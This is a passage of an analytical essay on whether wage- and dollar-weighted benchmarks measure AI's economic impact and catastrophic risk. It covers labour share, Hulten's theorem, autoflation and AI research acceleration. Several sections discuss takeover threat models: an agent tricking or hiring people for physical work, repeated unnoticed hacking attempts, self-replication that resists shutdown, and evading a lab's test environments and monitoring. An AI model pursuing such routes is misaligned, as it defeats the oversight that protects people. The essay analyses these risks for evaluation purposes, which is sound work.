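| AI does only new work, and existing jobs continue | $150 | $60 | 40% |

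In the last case nobody loses pay, but the labour share falls further than when a quarter of the work disappears. A benchmark weighted by the old wages would not show this, because nobody was paid to do the new work. This resembles the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people remain prosperous but the economy depends on them less and less.

Average pay would be a worse measure of risk. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages rise at first as AI automates a growing share of tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages therefore wouldn't be much reassurance.

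The labour share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as companies gaining more power to set prices. It also doesn't show who makes decisions, since a manager who approves whatever an AI system recommends still draws a salary. And a stable labour share can hide a shift of pay from most workers to a small number of highly paid ones.

The labour share is also a late signal, and a representative benchmark could show earlier how far it might fall. If labour's share of national income were 60%, an agent that could do a quarter of all work, weighted by wages, would put at most 15% of national income at risk. Whether workers lost that income would depend on what employers did and whether the workers found new jobs.

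Another approach is to count layoffs. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes a tool that estimates the wages lost to job cuts that companies attribute to AI. There were more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026. If those workers earned the national average, they lost about $7 billion a year, or 0.06% of all wages. Computer research scientists earn a similar amount in total, so a wage-weighted measure would give these layoffs about the same weight as automating that whole occupation.

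The dashboard doesn't count jobs that AI creates, productivity gains, or new jobs that laid-off workers find, so it is a poor measure of people's overall economic position. It also leaves out employers who use AI without announcing it, or who simply stop hiring.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI might differ from earlier technologies, which replaced workers but also led to new kinds of work. Machines such as the calculator automated narrow tasks and left people to do the thinking around them. AI might be able to do that thinking too, as well as whatever new jobs appear. This argument is persuasive for work on a computer but less so for physical work, because robots would have to improve a great deal before employers stopped needing people altogether.

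Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters would struggle to stop this because their economic, political and cultural influence would weaken together, so they couldn't easily use one to defend the others. But that depends on timing. If people still had strong political rights when wages began to fall, they could tax AI profits and share out the money before losing the power to do so. The argument shows that this might fail, but not that it would.

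Pensioners are a possible counterexample to the theory. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have considerable political influence and receive a large part of public spending. Votes and property can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and those workers' taxes largely fund their pensions. Nobody has seen what would happen if almost everyone depended on public support, with very few workers left to fund it.

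A different criticism concerns the assumptions about technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that gradual accounts combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a steady loss of human power, two trends that might not be compatible. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and stable trade, and a society with failing institutions might not be able to maintain them.

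This seems a more serious problem for Kasirzadeh, in whose scenario AI weakens economic and political systems until they are more likely to collapse. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, factories and power stations run well, but people have less say in what they are for. Still, their argument needs AI to keep improving until it can do nearly all valuable work. If progress stalled while people were still essential for a tenth of that work, those people might keep substantial bargaining power.

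### When control needs every kind of work

That last point also applies to a sudden takeover. To stay in control without human help, AI systems would need more than programming skill. They would have to keep the electricity on, make replacement chips, repair equipment such as electrical transformers, and defend all of this against people trying to take it back.

Developers reason in a similar way about narrower dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes severe harm as requiring "a chain of successful steps", and OpenAI places safeguards along the whole chain so that an attacker who gets past one may still fail at the next. This passage is about people misusing AI, but the same logic would apply to an AI system acting on its own. In Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, a team has to design a biological or chemical agent, test it, prepare it for use and spread it, and some of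 those steps involve physical work.

OpenAI comes closer to the question of control when it describes autonomous replication and adaptation. A model with this capability could survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, and acquire enough resources to keep operating and expand. It would also commit crimes that together caused severe harm. OpenAI is still researching this danger and doesn't yet track it the way it tracks cyberattacks.

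If every step is necessary, the weakest one limits the chance of success. An agent that scores 95% in nine necessary domains and 5% in the tenth averages 86% but will usually fail. Long chains are difficult even without a weak step. An agent with a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent steps has only a 35% chance of completing all ten.

Repeated attempts change this calculation. An agent with a 5% chance of success at a step has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. So an agent's weakness in one domain offers good protection only if people notice its failures and respond. An agent may be able to try many times to break into a computer system without being noticed, but it probably couldn't do so if it openly tried to seize a power station.

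An agent can also get people to do what it can't do itself, for instance by hiring or tricking an electrician. The need for physical work is therefore a bigger obstacle to keeping control without people than to seizing it. A test of whether an agent could take control should measure what it can get done by any means, including persuasion and payment.

The weak point can also disappear quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 models could find security flaws and build parts of an attack, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on well-protected targets without help. Less than two months later, it released Astra, which could carry out such an attack without help.

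Some ways of losing control of an AI model might require very few abilities. OpenAI warns that a model that has strong hacking skills and can carry out a long series of actions without human direction might get around the company's isolated test environments and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to detect and limit the other risks. Neither ability involves physical work, and the second has no wage weight because it isn't an occupation.

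Suppose two agents have the following scores on tests of similar difficulty:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 90 | 50 |
| Long unsupervised work | 80 | 50 |
| Persuasion | 20 | 50 |
| Equipment repair | 10 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |
| Highest | 90 | 50 |
| Lowest | 10 | 50 |

The averages are identical. If a single strong ability is enough for catastrophe, X is more dangerous, and if all four are necessary, Y is. When there are several possible routes, the two rules can be combined:

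```
score for one route  =  the lowest score among the abilities it needs
overall score        =  the highest score among the routes
```

If one route needs only hacking and long unsupervised work, X scores 80 on it and Y scores 50. If another needs all four abilities, X scores 10 and Y scores 50. X's overall score is 80 and Y's is 50, so X is more worrying even though it can barely repair anything. Someone who thought only the second route was realistic would worry more about Y. Wage data can't settle this disagreement about which abilities are necessary.

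Designers can't simply take the highest or lowest result from an existing benchmark of many occupations, because both are very sensitive to chance. GDPval's public set has five tasks for each of 44 occupations. If each task gave a single pass-or-fail result and an agent had a 50% chance of passing each one, it would have a 75% chance of failing all five tasks in at least one occupation, and the same chance of passing all five in at least one. Its lowest score would usually be zero and its highest 100%, even though its true ability was the same in every occupation. Measuring an agent's weakest or strongest domain reliably takes many tasks in each of a few domains, but benchmarks of the whole economy tend to cover many domains with only a few tasks each.

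## Whether wages and prices measure difficulty and economic value

Prices are a poor guide to difficulty, so a rise in a dollar-weighted score is weak evidence that agents can do harder work, though people tend to read it that way. Economists have good reasons for treating prices as a guide to value, but those reasons hold best for small changes. The other common conclusion, that the economy will gain in proportion to the score, is therefore most reliable when the change is small.

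### What goes into a price

The price of a job is the hours it takes multiplied by the pay per hour. Hourly pay depends partly on skill and partly on scarcity. If a new law required bookkeepers to hold a licence that took five years to earn, bookkeeping would become more expensive but no harder for an agent.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated GDPval's dollar values from hours and median wages, so two accounting tasks that each take five hours have the same value, even if one is routine and the other is too hard for most accountants. Professionals also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5. In the public set, at least half of the ratings fall between 3 and 4, while dollar values range from $12.59 to $4,114.20. Most of the spread in dollar values probably comes from the hours, which range from 0.5 to 100.

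In the Remote Labor Index, Brand and Burnham found that the hours freelancers reported correlate well with what they were paid, which they take as a sign that the hours are fairly realistic. Part of the correlation may arise because some freelancers estimated a fair price instead of reporting a payment, presumably with the hours in mind. Longer projects also didn't always cost more. Among the ten public projects, the flat redesign was the most expensive and took 22 hours, while the earbud animations took 60.

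Price and time are poor guides to how difficult a task is for an agent, as comparing benchmarks shows. Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark covers banking, consulting and legal tasks, and Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project.

| | Average time for a professional | Average price | Price per hour | Best score, February 2026 |
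|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours | $633 | $22 | 4% |
| GDPval, public set | 9.5 hours | $398 | $42 | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | possibly over $600 | possibly over $300 | 30% |

Agents should have scored about the same on the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents if price measured difficulty, and highest on APEX-Agents of the three if time did. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because APEX-Agents uses a language model to check answers against a list of requirements, and its designers deliberately made the tasks hard for models. But the designers' choice is also a reason not to use price as a substitute for difficulty, since a task can be made harder for agents without changing what a client would pay for it.

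A high price may partly be a sign that a task is easier for machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that the next tasks companies automate will tend to be those with high labour costs. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things people find easy, such as walking. They present the link between labour costs and automation as an assumption that other researchers could test.

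### Does success fall as tasks get longer?

Since price depends heavily on time, it matters whether agents do worse on longer tasks. The two best-known benchmarks of paid work give conflicting results. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on GDPval tasks of up to two hours and that win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety grouped Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken professionals and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length.

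A much larger study falls between these results. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. Workers with experience of each task judged whether a manager would accept the output without edits, which happened 60% of the time. The researchers then fitted this equation:

```
log-odds of success = a + b × log₁₀(hours a person needs)
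```

The slope b shows how much success falls when a task takes ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues estimate it at −0.27, so a model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed at about 53% of ten-hour tasks. They calculate a slope of −1.08 for an earlier study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. With that slope, the same model's success rate would fall from 60% to 34%. METR's tasks were mostly in software engineering and research, and many had a single correct answer.

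The likeliest reason for the clash between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is the mix of tasks. The Center for AI Safety notes that some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as playtesting a real-time game, are still beyond current models, while they can finish some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours. If the longer projects include more of the work that suits agents, success can rise with length overall even though it falls within every kind of work. Here is an invented example:

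| | Short projects | Long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6 successes out of 20 (30%) | 12 out of 60 (20%) |
| 3D modelling | 4 out of 80 (5%) | 1 out of 40 (2.5%) |
| Total | 10 out of 100 (10%) | 13 out of 100 (13%) |

Tasks that take people the same number of hours can also differ in how hard they are for agents. Brand and Burnham think the Remote Labor Index projects take so long because multimedia work involves many fiddly details. A person has to adjust these one at a time, but an agent may be able to write a script that adjusts them in seconds. Mertens and colleagues suggest that how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer reflects how many steps depend on earlier ones. On that view, ten more hours of repetitive adjustments would barely lower the success rate, but ten more hours of analysis would lower it a lot, because an early mistake would ruin all the later steps.

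Their results by type of job partly support this explanation. The slope is −0.39 for personal care and service, −0.29 for computing and about zero for legal work. In roughly half of the job families, it can't be distinguished from zero. But the legal estimate comes from only 600 ratings, so the decline there could still be as steep as in computing.

The agents also worked under different conditions. Patwardhan and colleagues report that GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals on GDPval, or about four and a half minutes per task. The newer agents on the Remote Labor Index had up to 24 hours and a second agent to criticize their drafts. Working briefly probably lowers performance most on long tasks. Newer models alone are a less likely explanation, because Mertens and colleagues found that 2025 models improved on earlier ones by about the same amount at every task length.

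Differences in grading might matter too. Judges on the Remote Labor Index have up to 20 minutes for each project, however long it took to make, while GDPval's graders spent over an hour per comparison on average. With so little time, judges could miss faults in large projects, which would make agents look better at long work than they are. This is unlikely to have had much effect in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, because the researchers also checked every success.

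Finally, the Remote Labor Index has too few successes to reveal a gentle decline in success rates as projects get longer. Claude Fable 5 completed about 38 of the 240 projects. If the projects were divided by length into four equal groups, the success rate in each would have a margin of error of around 9 percentage points. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, making projects ten times longer would reduce a 15.8% success rate to 12.5%, a drop too small to detect with so few projects. METR's slope would reduce it to 6%, which would be much easier to detect. So the Remote Labor Index probably conflicts with METR's steep decline, but not with a shallow one.

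Researchers could settle most of this by running the same agents on both benchmarks, with the same time limits and graders, and estimating the effect of length separately for each kind of work.

Whether higher-priced tasks are harder affects a dollar-weighted score. On GDPval, long tasks have high dollar values and models did worse on them, so weighting by dollars would probably lower the scores. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects also tend to cost more, but agents don't seem to do worse on them. This suggests that Fable 5's unreported share of the money is closer to its automation rate of 15.8% than to the 7.6% it would have earned from projects as cheap as Manus's, though the $22,500 project could overturn that estimate.

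### Small savings and Hulten's theorem

Even if prices are a poor measure of difficulty, they could still be a good measure of value. The best argument for this is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, state it as follows:

```
d log TFP = λ₁ × d log A₁ + λ₂ × d log A₂ + … + λₙ × d log Aₙ
```

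TFP, or total factor productivity, is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. A is the productivity of one producer, and λ is that producer's sales divided by GDP. For a small improvement, this means:

```
percentage rise in output  ≈  task's share of costs × percentage saved on the task
```

If bookkeeping accounts for 2% of all costs and an agent makes it 10% cheaper, output can rise by about 0.2%, because the economy can do the same bookkeeping and use the 0.2% of resources it saves to make other things. This calculation requires only bookkeeping's share of costs and the size of the saving, not how bookkeeping is done or which industries use it.

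When a technology makes labour more productive, the relevant share is producers' spending on that labour divided by GDP, so wage-bill weights are almost exactly what the theorem requires. Managers earn 14.9% of wages. If labour receives 60% of national income, that is about 8.9% of GDP, so saving 10% on management would raise output by roughly 0.9%. The same saving on computing work, which accounts for 5.8% of wages, would raise output by 0.35%, but equal weights would give the two savings the same value.

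The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which companies keep buying each kind of work until the last hour is worth what it costs. Prices are a worse guide to value where a supplier has a monopoly or a tax distorts what people buy. Even in an efficient economy, a price measures only what a little more or less of something is worth. A company that pays $50 to fix its checkout page might have paid $5,000 if nobody had offered to do it for less.

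Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics, applies the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He takes an estimate of which tasks AI could affect and weights them by wages, which gives about 20% of the total. He expects companies to find AI profitable for a little under a quarter of that within ten years, leaving about 4.6%. Using early experiments with AI tools, he puts the average saving on those tasks at around 14% of their cost. The product is the expected gain in productivity:

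```
4.6% × 14.4%  ≈  0.66% over ten years
```

Jones and Tonetti note that the economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his forecast. Both forecasts depend on the share of work affected and the saving on that work, and a weighted benchmark score can at best help estimate the share.

The saving can be much smaller than the score. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens if a professional asks a model to do each GDPval task, checks the result, and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. A task costs $361 on average when a professional does it alone, and checking a model's work costs $86. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the total comes to:

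```
model + checking + redoing failures  =  $0.76 + $86 + 61% × $361  ≈  $307
```

A success rate of 39% thus reduces the cost by only 15%. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have made the work about 11% more expensive, because the professional would have spent so much time checking bad output. These figures leave out the cost of serious mistakes that nobody catches, but they may be too pessimistic, because professionals would learn which tasks weren't worth giving to the model.

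### Large changes and bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is an approximation that gets less accurate as changes get larger. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales equal to about 4% of US GDP, so the theorem gives them equal weight. But if Walmart closed, people could shop elsewhere, while almost every business would struggle without electricity.

Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily buyers can replace one thing with another. In a simple model where everything else stays the same, output is:

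```
Y = (s × x^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))
```

Suppose a sector that makes up 4% of the economy loses 90% of its output. If other sectors' output can easily substitute for the lost output (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 2), total output falls by about 5%. If substitution is difficult (σ = 0.5), total output falls by 26%. The sector has the same weight in a dollar-weighted score in both cases, because its original share of the economy is the same.

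Given oil's share of the economy at the time, the theorem implies that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.23%. Baqaee and Farhi also allowed for the rise in that share as oil became scarce, and got a reduction of 0.61%.

For large improvements, the error often goes the other way, because making one thing abundant doesn't help much if something else limits production. Economists call the tasks that limit production weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

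Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes Jones's article in the summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so making it free would have a limited benefit. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%.

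The formula above gives the same 19% if σ is 0.2 and the output of half of all tasks becomes unlimited. Changing σ changes the answer a great deal:

| Share of tasks with unlimited output | Rise in GDP if σ = 0.2 | If σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% |
| 90% | 78% | 168% | 900% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate. Agents would score 50% on a perfect wage-weighted benchmark in every column of the middle row, so an investor couldn't tell from the score alone whether to expect GDP to rise by a fifth or to double. These figures also assume that people who had done cognitive work don't move into the remaining tasks. If they did, output would rise further.

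A ten-point gain also raises output more at the top of the scale than at the bottom, although a dollar-weighted score counts both as equal progress. With σ at 0.3, going from 0% to 10% of tasks raises output by about 5%, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by about 35%.

Jones and Tonetti find some evidence for weak links in the history of computing. A modern chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to owners of computers and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If businesses could easily have substituted more computing for the work computers didn't do, they would probably have spent a growing share of their money on computing as it got cheaper.

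They also simulate future growth. If automation continues as it has across the economy as a whole, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. To calibrate the model, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". The exact dates therefore deserve little confidence.

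*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that bottlenecks may matter less than this. Even if regulation or a preference for human-made goods kept large parts of the economy from being automated, output could still rise enormously before those parts held it back. Bottlenecks might also be short-lived, because people would have a strong incentive to remove them. The bottom row of the table gives some support to the claim about output, since a 168% rise, though finite, would transform an economy. Jones and Tonetti agree that automating the last weak links would cause explosive growth. The disagreement is mainly about how long those links will last, which can't be determined from today's wages or prices.

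### Autoflation and changing weights

If agents make work cheaper, they also change the weights in a dollar-weighted score. Mazeika and colleagues deal with this in the Remote Labor Index through a measure they call autoflation, the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing a fixed set of projects:

```
autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful way to do each project)
                  / (sum of what the professionals charged)
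```

The cheapest way to complete a project can be to use the professional or any of the agents tested. An agent that fails a project is assigned an infinite cost, so the project keeps its original price unless another agent succeeds.

Take two tasks that each cost $500, and suppose an agent can now do one of them for $50.

```
share automated at old prices:  500 / (500 + 500)       =  50%
share automated at new prices:   50 / (50 + 500)        =   9%
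autoflation:                    1 − (50 + 500) / 1,000  =  45%
```

Valued at old prices, the agent can do half of the work that clients used to pay for, but that work makes up only 9% of spending at new prices because automation has made it cheap. Autoflation measures how much clients save. Both 50% and 9% could accurately describe AI's share of the work in this market, depending on which prices are used.

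Autoflation works like a fixed-basket price index, which statisticians calculate by pricing the same shopping list every year. A fixed basket takes no account of people buying more of whatever gets cheaper. A current-basket index uses what people buy now and asks how much that would have cost at the old prices. In the example, the results depend on how many copies of the $50 task clients decide to buy:

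| Copies of the cheap task | Total spending | Share spent on automated work | Price fall, current basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $550 | 9% | 45% |
| 10 | $1,000 | 50% | 82% |
| 20 | $1,500 | 67% | 86% |

If the price of an automated task falls by 90%, the task keeps its weight only if clients buy ten times as much of it. If they buy less, its weight shrinks, as happened with computers. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that shifts towards sectors with slow productivity growth reduced total US productivity growth by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014. A wage-weighted benchmark with up-to-date weights would similarly give increasing weight to tasks agents can't yet do.

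Old and new weights are both valid, but old weights show how much of the original work agents have learned to do, while new weights show where the next small saving would be worth most. To estimate the total gain from a large change, economists can apply Hulten's theorem in small steps and update the weights after each one. For example, if the amount of software grows a thousandfold and its weight stays fixed at 2%, the estimated gain in output is about 15%. If σ is 0.5 and the weight shrinks from 2% as software grows, the estimated gain is only about 2%.

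Autoflation has a clear advantage over the automation rate because it includes the agent's costs. An agent that spends $150 completing a $100 project raises the automation rate but leaves autoflation unchanged, because hiring the professional is still cheaper.

Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose Fable 5 had spent $100 on each of the 240 projects. With 38 successes, that is about $632 for each usable result, almost exactly the average price of having a professional do the work. Autoflation would count only $100 for each success, as if clients knew in advance which projects to give the agent. It also leaves out the time clients spend checking the agent's work, which took up much of the potential saving on GDPval.

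Testing more agents can only raise autoflation, because the formula uses the cheapest success by any agent. Some of the increase could come from luck or from judges accepting bad work, so the researchers check every success themselves. In October 2025 autoflation was close to zero, as expected when the best agent completed only six projects.

### Testing scores against the economy

If a weighted score rises alongside productivity, pay or employment, that isn't enough to show that the score predicts them. Researchers would need separate scores for many occupations, recorded before the economic changes they are meant to predict. They could then check whether output per hour, wages or hiring changed more in occupations where agents scored well, and whether the scores predicted this better than a general test of AI ability. To compare weighting schemes, they could add up the occupation results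 under each scheme and see which total came closest to the change in the whole economy.

GDPval's results by occupation could serve as a starting point, but they cover only 44 occupations. With so few, a correlation weaker than about 0.3 could not be distinguished from chance, and interest rates or changes in demand could easily hide an effect of that size.

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) ran part of such a test in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. They used language models to write questions for every US occupation. They put the cost at under $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's tasks. For the occupations in GDPval, their questions predicted the GDPval results better than general AI benchmarks did. This is useful for scoring hundreds of occupations, but it only shows that one benchmark predicts another.

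To estimate which tasks a chatbot could speed up, they also simulated workers using one, and compared the results with data on how people use Claude. For 79% of the tasks where they predicted substantial time savings, people used Claude very little, so a score based on what models can do was a poor guide to what people were using Claude for. Companies may be slow to adopt AI, or unable to use it because of privacy rules and proprietary software, which Wan and colleagues identify as the main obstacles apart from the limits of chatbots themselves. The simulated workers may also have saved more time than real ones would, and low use of Claude doesn't rule out heavy use of other models.

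Pay is especially hard to predict, because automating part of a job can push wages either way. Workers with expertise may earn more if AI takes over the routine parts, because the remaining work may require more of it. But pay may fall if AI takes over the expert parts, because more people can then do the job. Mertens and colleagues make this point about their own results, which measure what models can do, not whether employers use them. Wages in two occupations with the same score could therefore move in opposite directions.

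*Position* (2026), a November paper on predicting AI's impact on labour, recommends building benchmarks around the whole sequence of work in an occupation, including coordinating with colleagues and checking results. It also recommends that economists and people from each industry decide what counts as acceptable work. Such benchmarks should predict economic effects better than benchmarks of isolated tasks. Confirming that could take years, because Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that lasting effects are slow to appear in economic data.

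Better benchmarks may also do less to settle the argument over AI's economic effects than their designers hope. Wan and colleagues contrast Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add roughly 0.9–1.6% to GDP over a decade with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's view that it could make GDP grow by 10–20% a year. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

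## Whether dollar-weighted scores say anything about loss of control

OpenAI has used freelance earnings as evidence about a catastrophic risk. Its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini lists SWE-Lancer among the tests for AI self-improvement, one of the risks OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework. The card reports dollars earned as well as success rates. The older model o1 earned $137,125 on the manager tasks, while o4-mini earned at most $14,250 on those tasks and $56,375 on coding. OpenAI concluded that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the High threshold in any category.

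The dollar figures seem to have added very little to that conclusion. OpenAI explains that the models did well on well-specified coding tasks but poorly on more realistic or open-ended ones, and it doesn't mention earnings in that explanation. Earnings would have been hard to use anyway, because OpenAI defines High by comparison with a mid-career engineer, and nobody knows what such an engineer would earn on SWE-Lancer. o4-mini's combined earnings were about 14% of the $500,800 available, but the threshold for High could be at 30% or 90%.

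The manager earnings would have been a misleading guide to capability. o1, the older model, earned nearly ten times as much as o4-mini, but scored 23% to o4-mini's 24% on PaperBench, where models try to replicate recent AI research from scratch. The newer models also did much better than their predecessors on hacking challenges.

Comparing the share of coding tasks a model solved with the share of money it earned could have helped show whether it could handle bigger jobs, which was OpenAI's main doubt. A model that solved 30% of the tasks but earned only 10% of the money would be succeeding mostly at small jobs. The system card doesn't make this comparison.

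Other tests on OpenAI's list are closer to the danger. In one, models try to reproduce changes that OpenAI employees made to the company's code. o3 succeeded 44% of the time and o4-mini 39%. These tasks come directly from the jobs of OpenAI's research engineers, and OpenAI says a key goal of this work is to measure whether models can automate those jobs.

The August 2025 and February 2026 SWE-Lancer results described earlier come from launch announcements, where they show customers how well a model codes. The self-improvement evaluations in GPT-5's system card included 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. Choosing problems this way is also a kind of economic weighting, since delays are expensive, but it reflects what matters to an AI company instead of what Upwork clients pay for.

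### Risk ratings beside automation rates

A model can have a high risk rating and a low automation rate. OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in the biological and chemical category in July 2025, and GPT-5 in August. In the first Remote Labor Index results that October, ChatGPT agent completed three of the 240 freelance projects and GPT-5 completed four.

OpenAI made both decisions as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that either model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it considered the possibility serious enough to add safeguards. The ratings don't prove that the models were dangerous, but they show that a developer can have good reason to worry about a model that fails more than 98% of freelance projects, so a low automation rate is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

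Part of the explanation is that the tests measure different abilities. A model may be able to give dangerous advice but not to animate a pair of earbuds. Risk tests are also designed to measure the most a model can do. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI tested versions trained to answer even unsafe requests, and it gave the models 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, whereas a client on Upwork usually wants one good delivery.

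The number of attempts makes a large difference. o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges within 12 attempts. If every challenge were equally hard for it and the attempts were independent, its success rate on a single attempt would be only about 7%:

```
1 − (1 − 0.07)¹²  ≈  0.59
```

The actual single-attempt rate was probably higher, because some challenges are easier than others. But a success rate too low to be useful to a client may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

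Risk tests can also detect partial progress. OpenAI built two simulated computer networks and recorded which steps of an attack each model completed. Without help, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone in the easier network but failed to carry out the final exploit. SWE-Lancer gives $0 both to a model that fails at the last step of a coding job and to one that can't start, but the difference matters to someone watching for danger.

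The newer models on the Remote Labor Index are harder to compare. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects. It is presumably High in cybersecurity but below Critical, because OpenAI treated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High and found that a later one, GPT-5.6, couldn't carry out a complete attack on well-protected targets without help.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which completed 8.3% and 15.8%, were presumably among the models Anthropic assessed in its August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which would have met its threshold for automated research. The private version of the report was less definite, and METR calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

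METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Fable 5 was therefore near or past that threshold while still failing about 84% of freelance projects.

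These examples refute the idea that a low automation rate means low risk, since one good counterexample is enough, but they can't show how closely automation and risk are related in general. GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent had the same biological rating, so comparing them can't show whether higher ratings go with higher automation rates. The ratings also have only a few levels, and each developer defines its own. Testing conditions changed between October 2025 and July 2026, so some of the differences in automation rate don't come from the models.

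### Measuring the acceleration of AI research

To assess the risk of loss of control, evaluators can study whether AI is speeding up AI research, rather than infer the risk from paid work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

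METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one scale. The evaluators compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
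| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

A factor of 1.9 means Anthropic's models made almost two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

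Progress was already fast in the earlier period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time METR's comparison starts. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Progress can therefore accelerate for reasons other than AI doing more of the research.

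METR thinks such factors probably contributed in late 2025, but it guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the computing that researchers use to test ideas. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments, and that computing speeds up progress too. Tadepalli uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

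```
software progress  is proportional to  labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45
```

If labour and computing grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. But if Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was indirectly responsible for that computing too. The lower figure matters most to a government considering limits on research computing, since it suggests such limits would slow progress more than METR's figure implies.

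*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. If labour and computing matter equally and computing doesn't increase, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra suggests about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. These numbers are very uncertain, and a large increase in research computing would reduce them.

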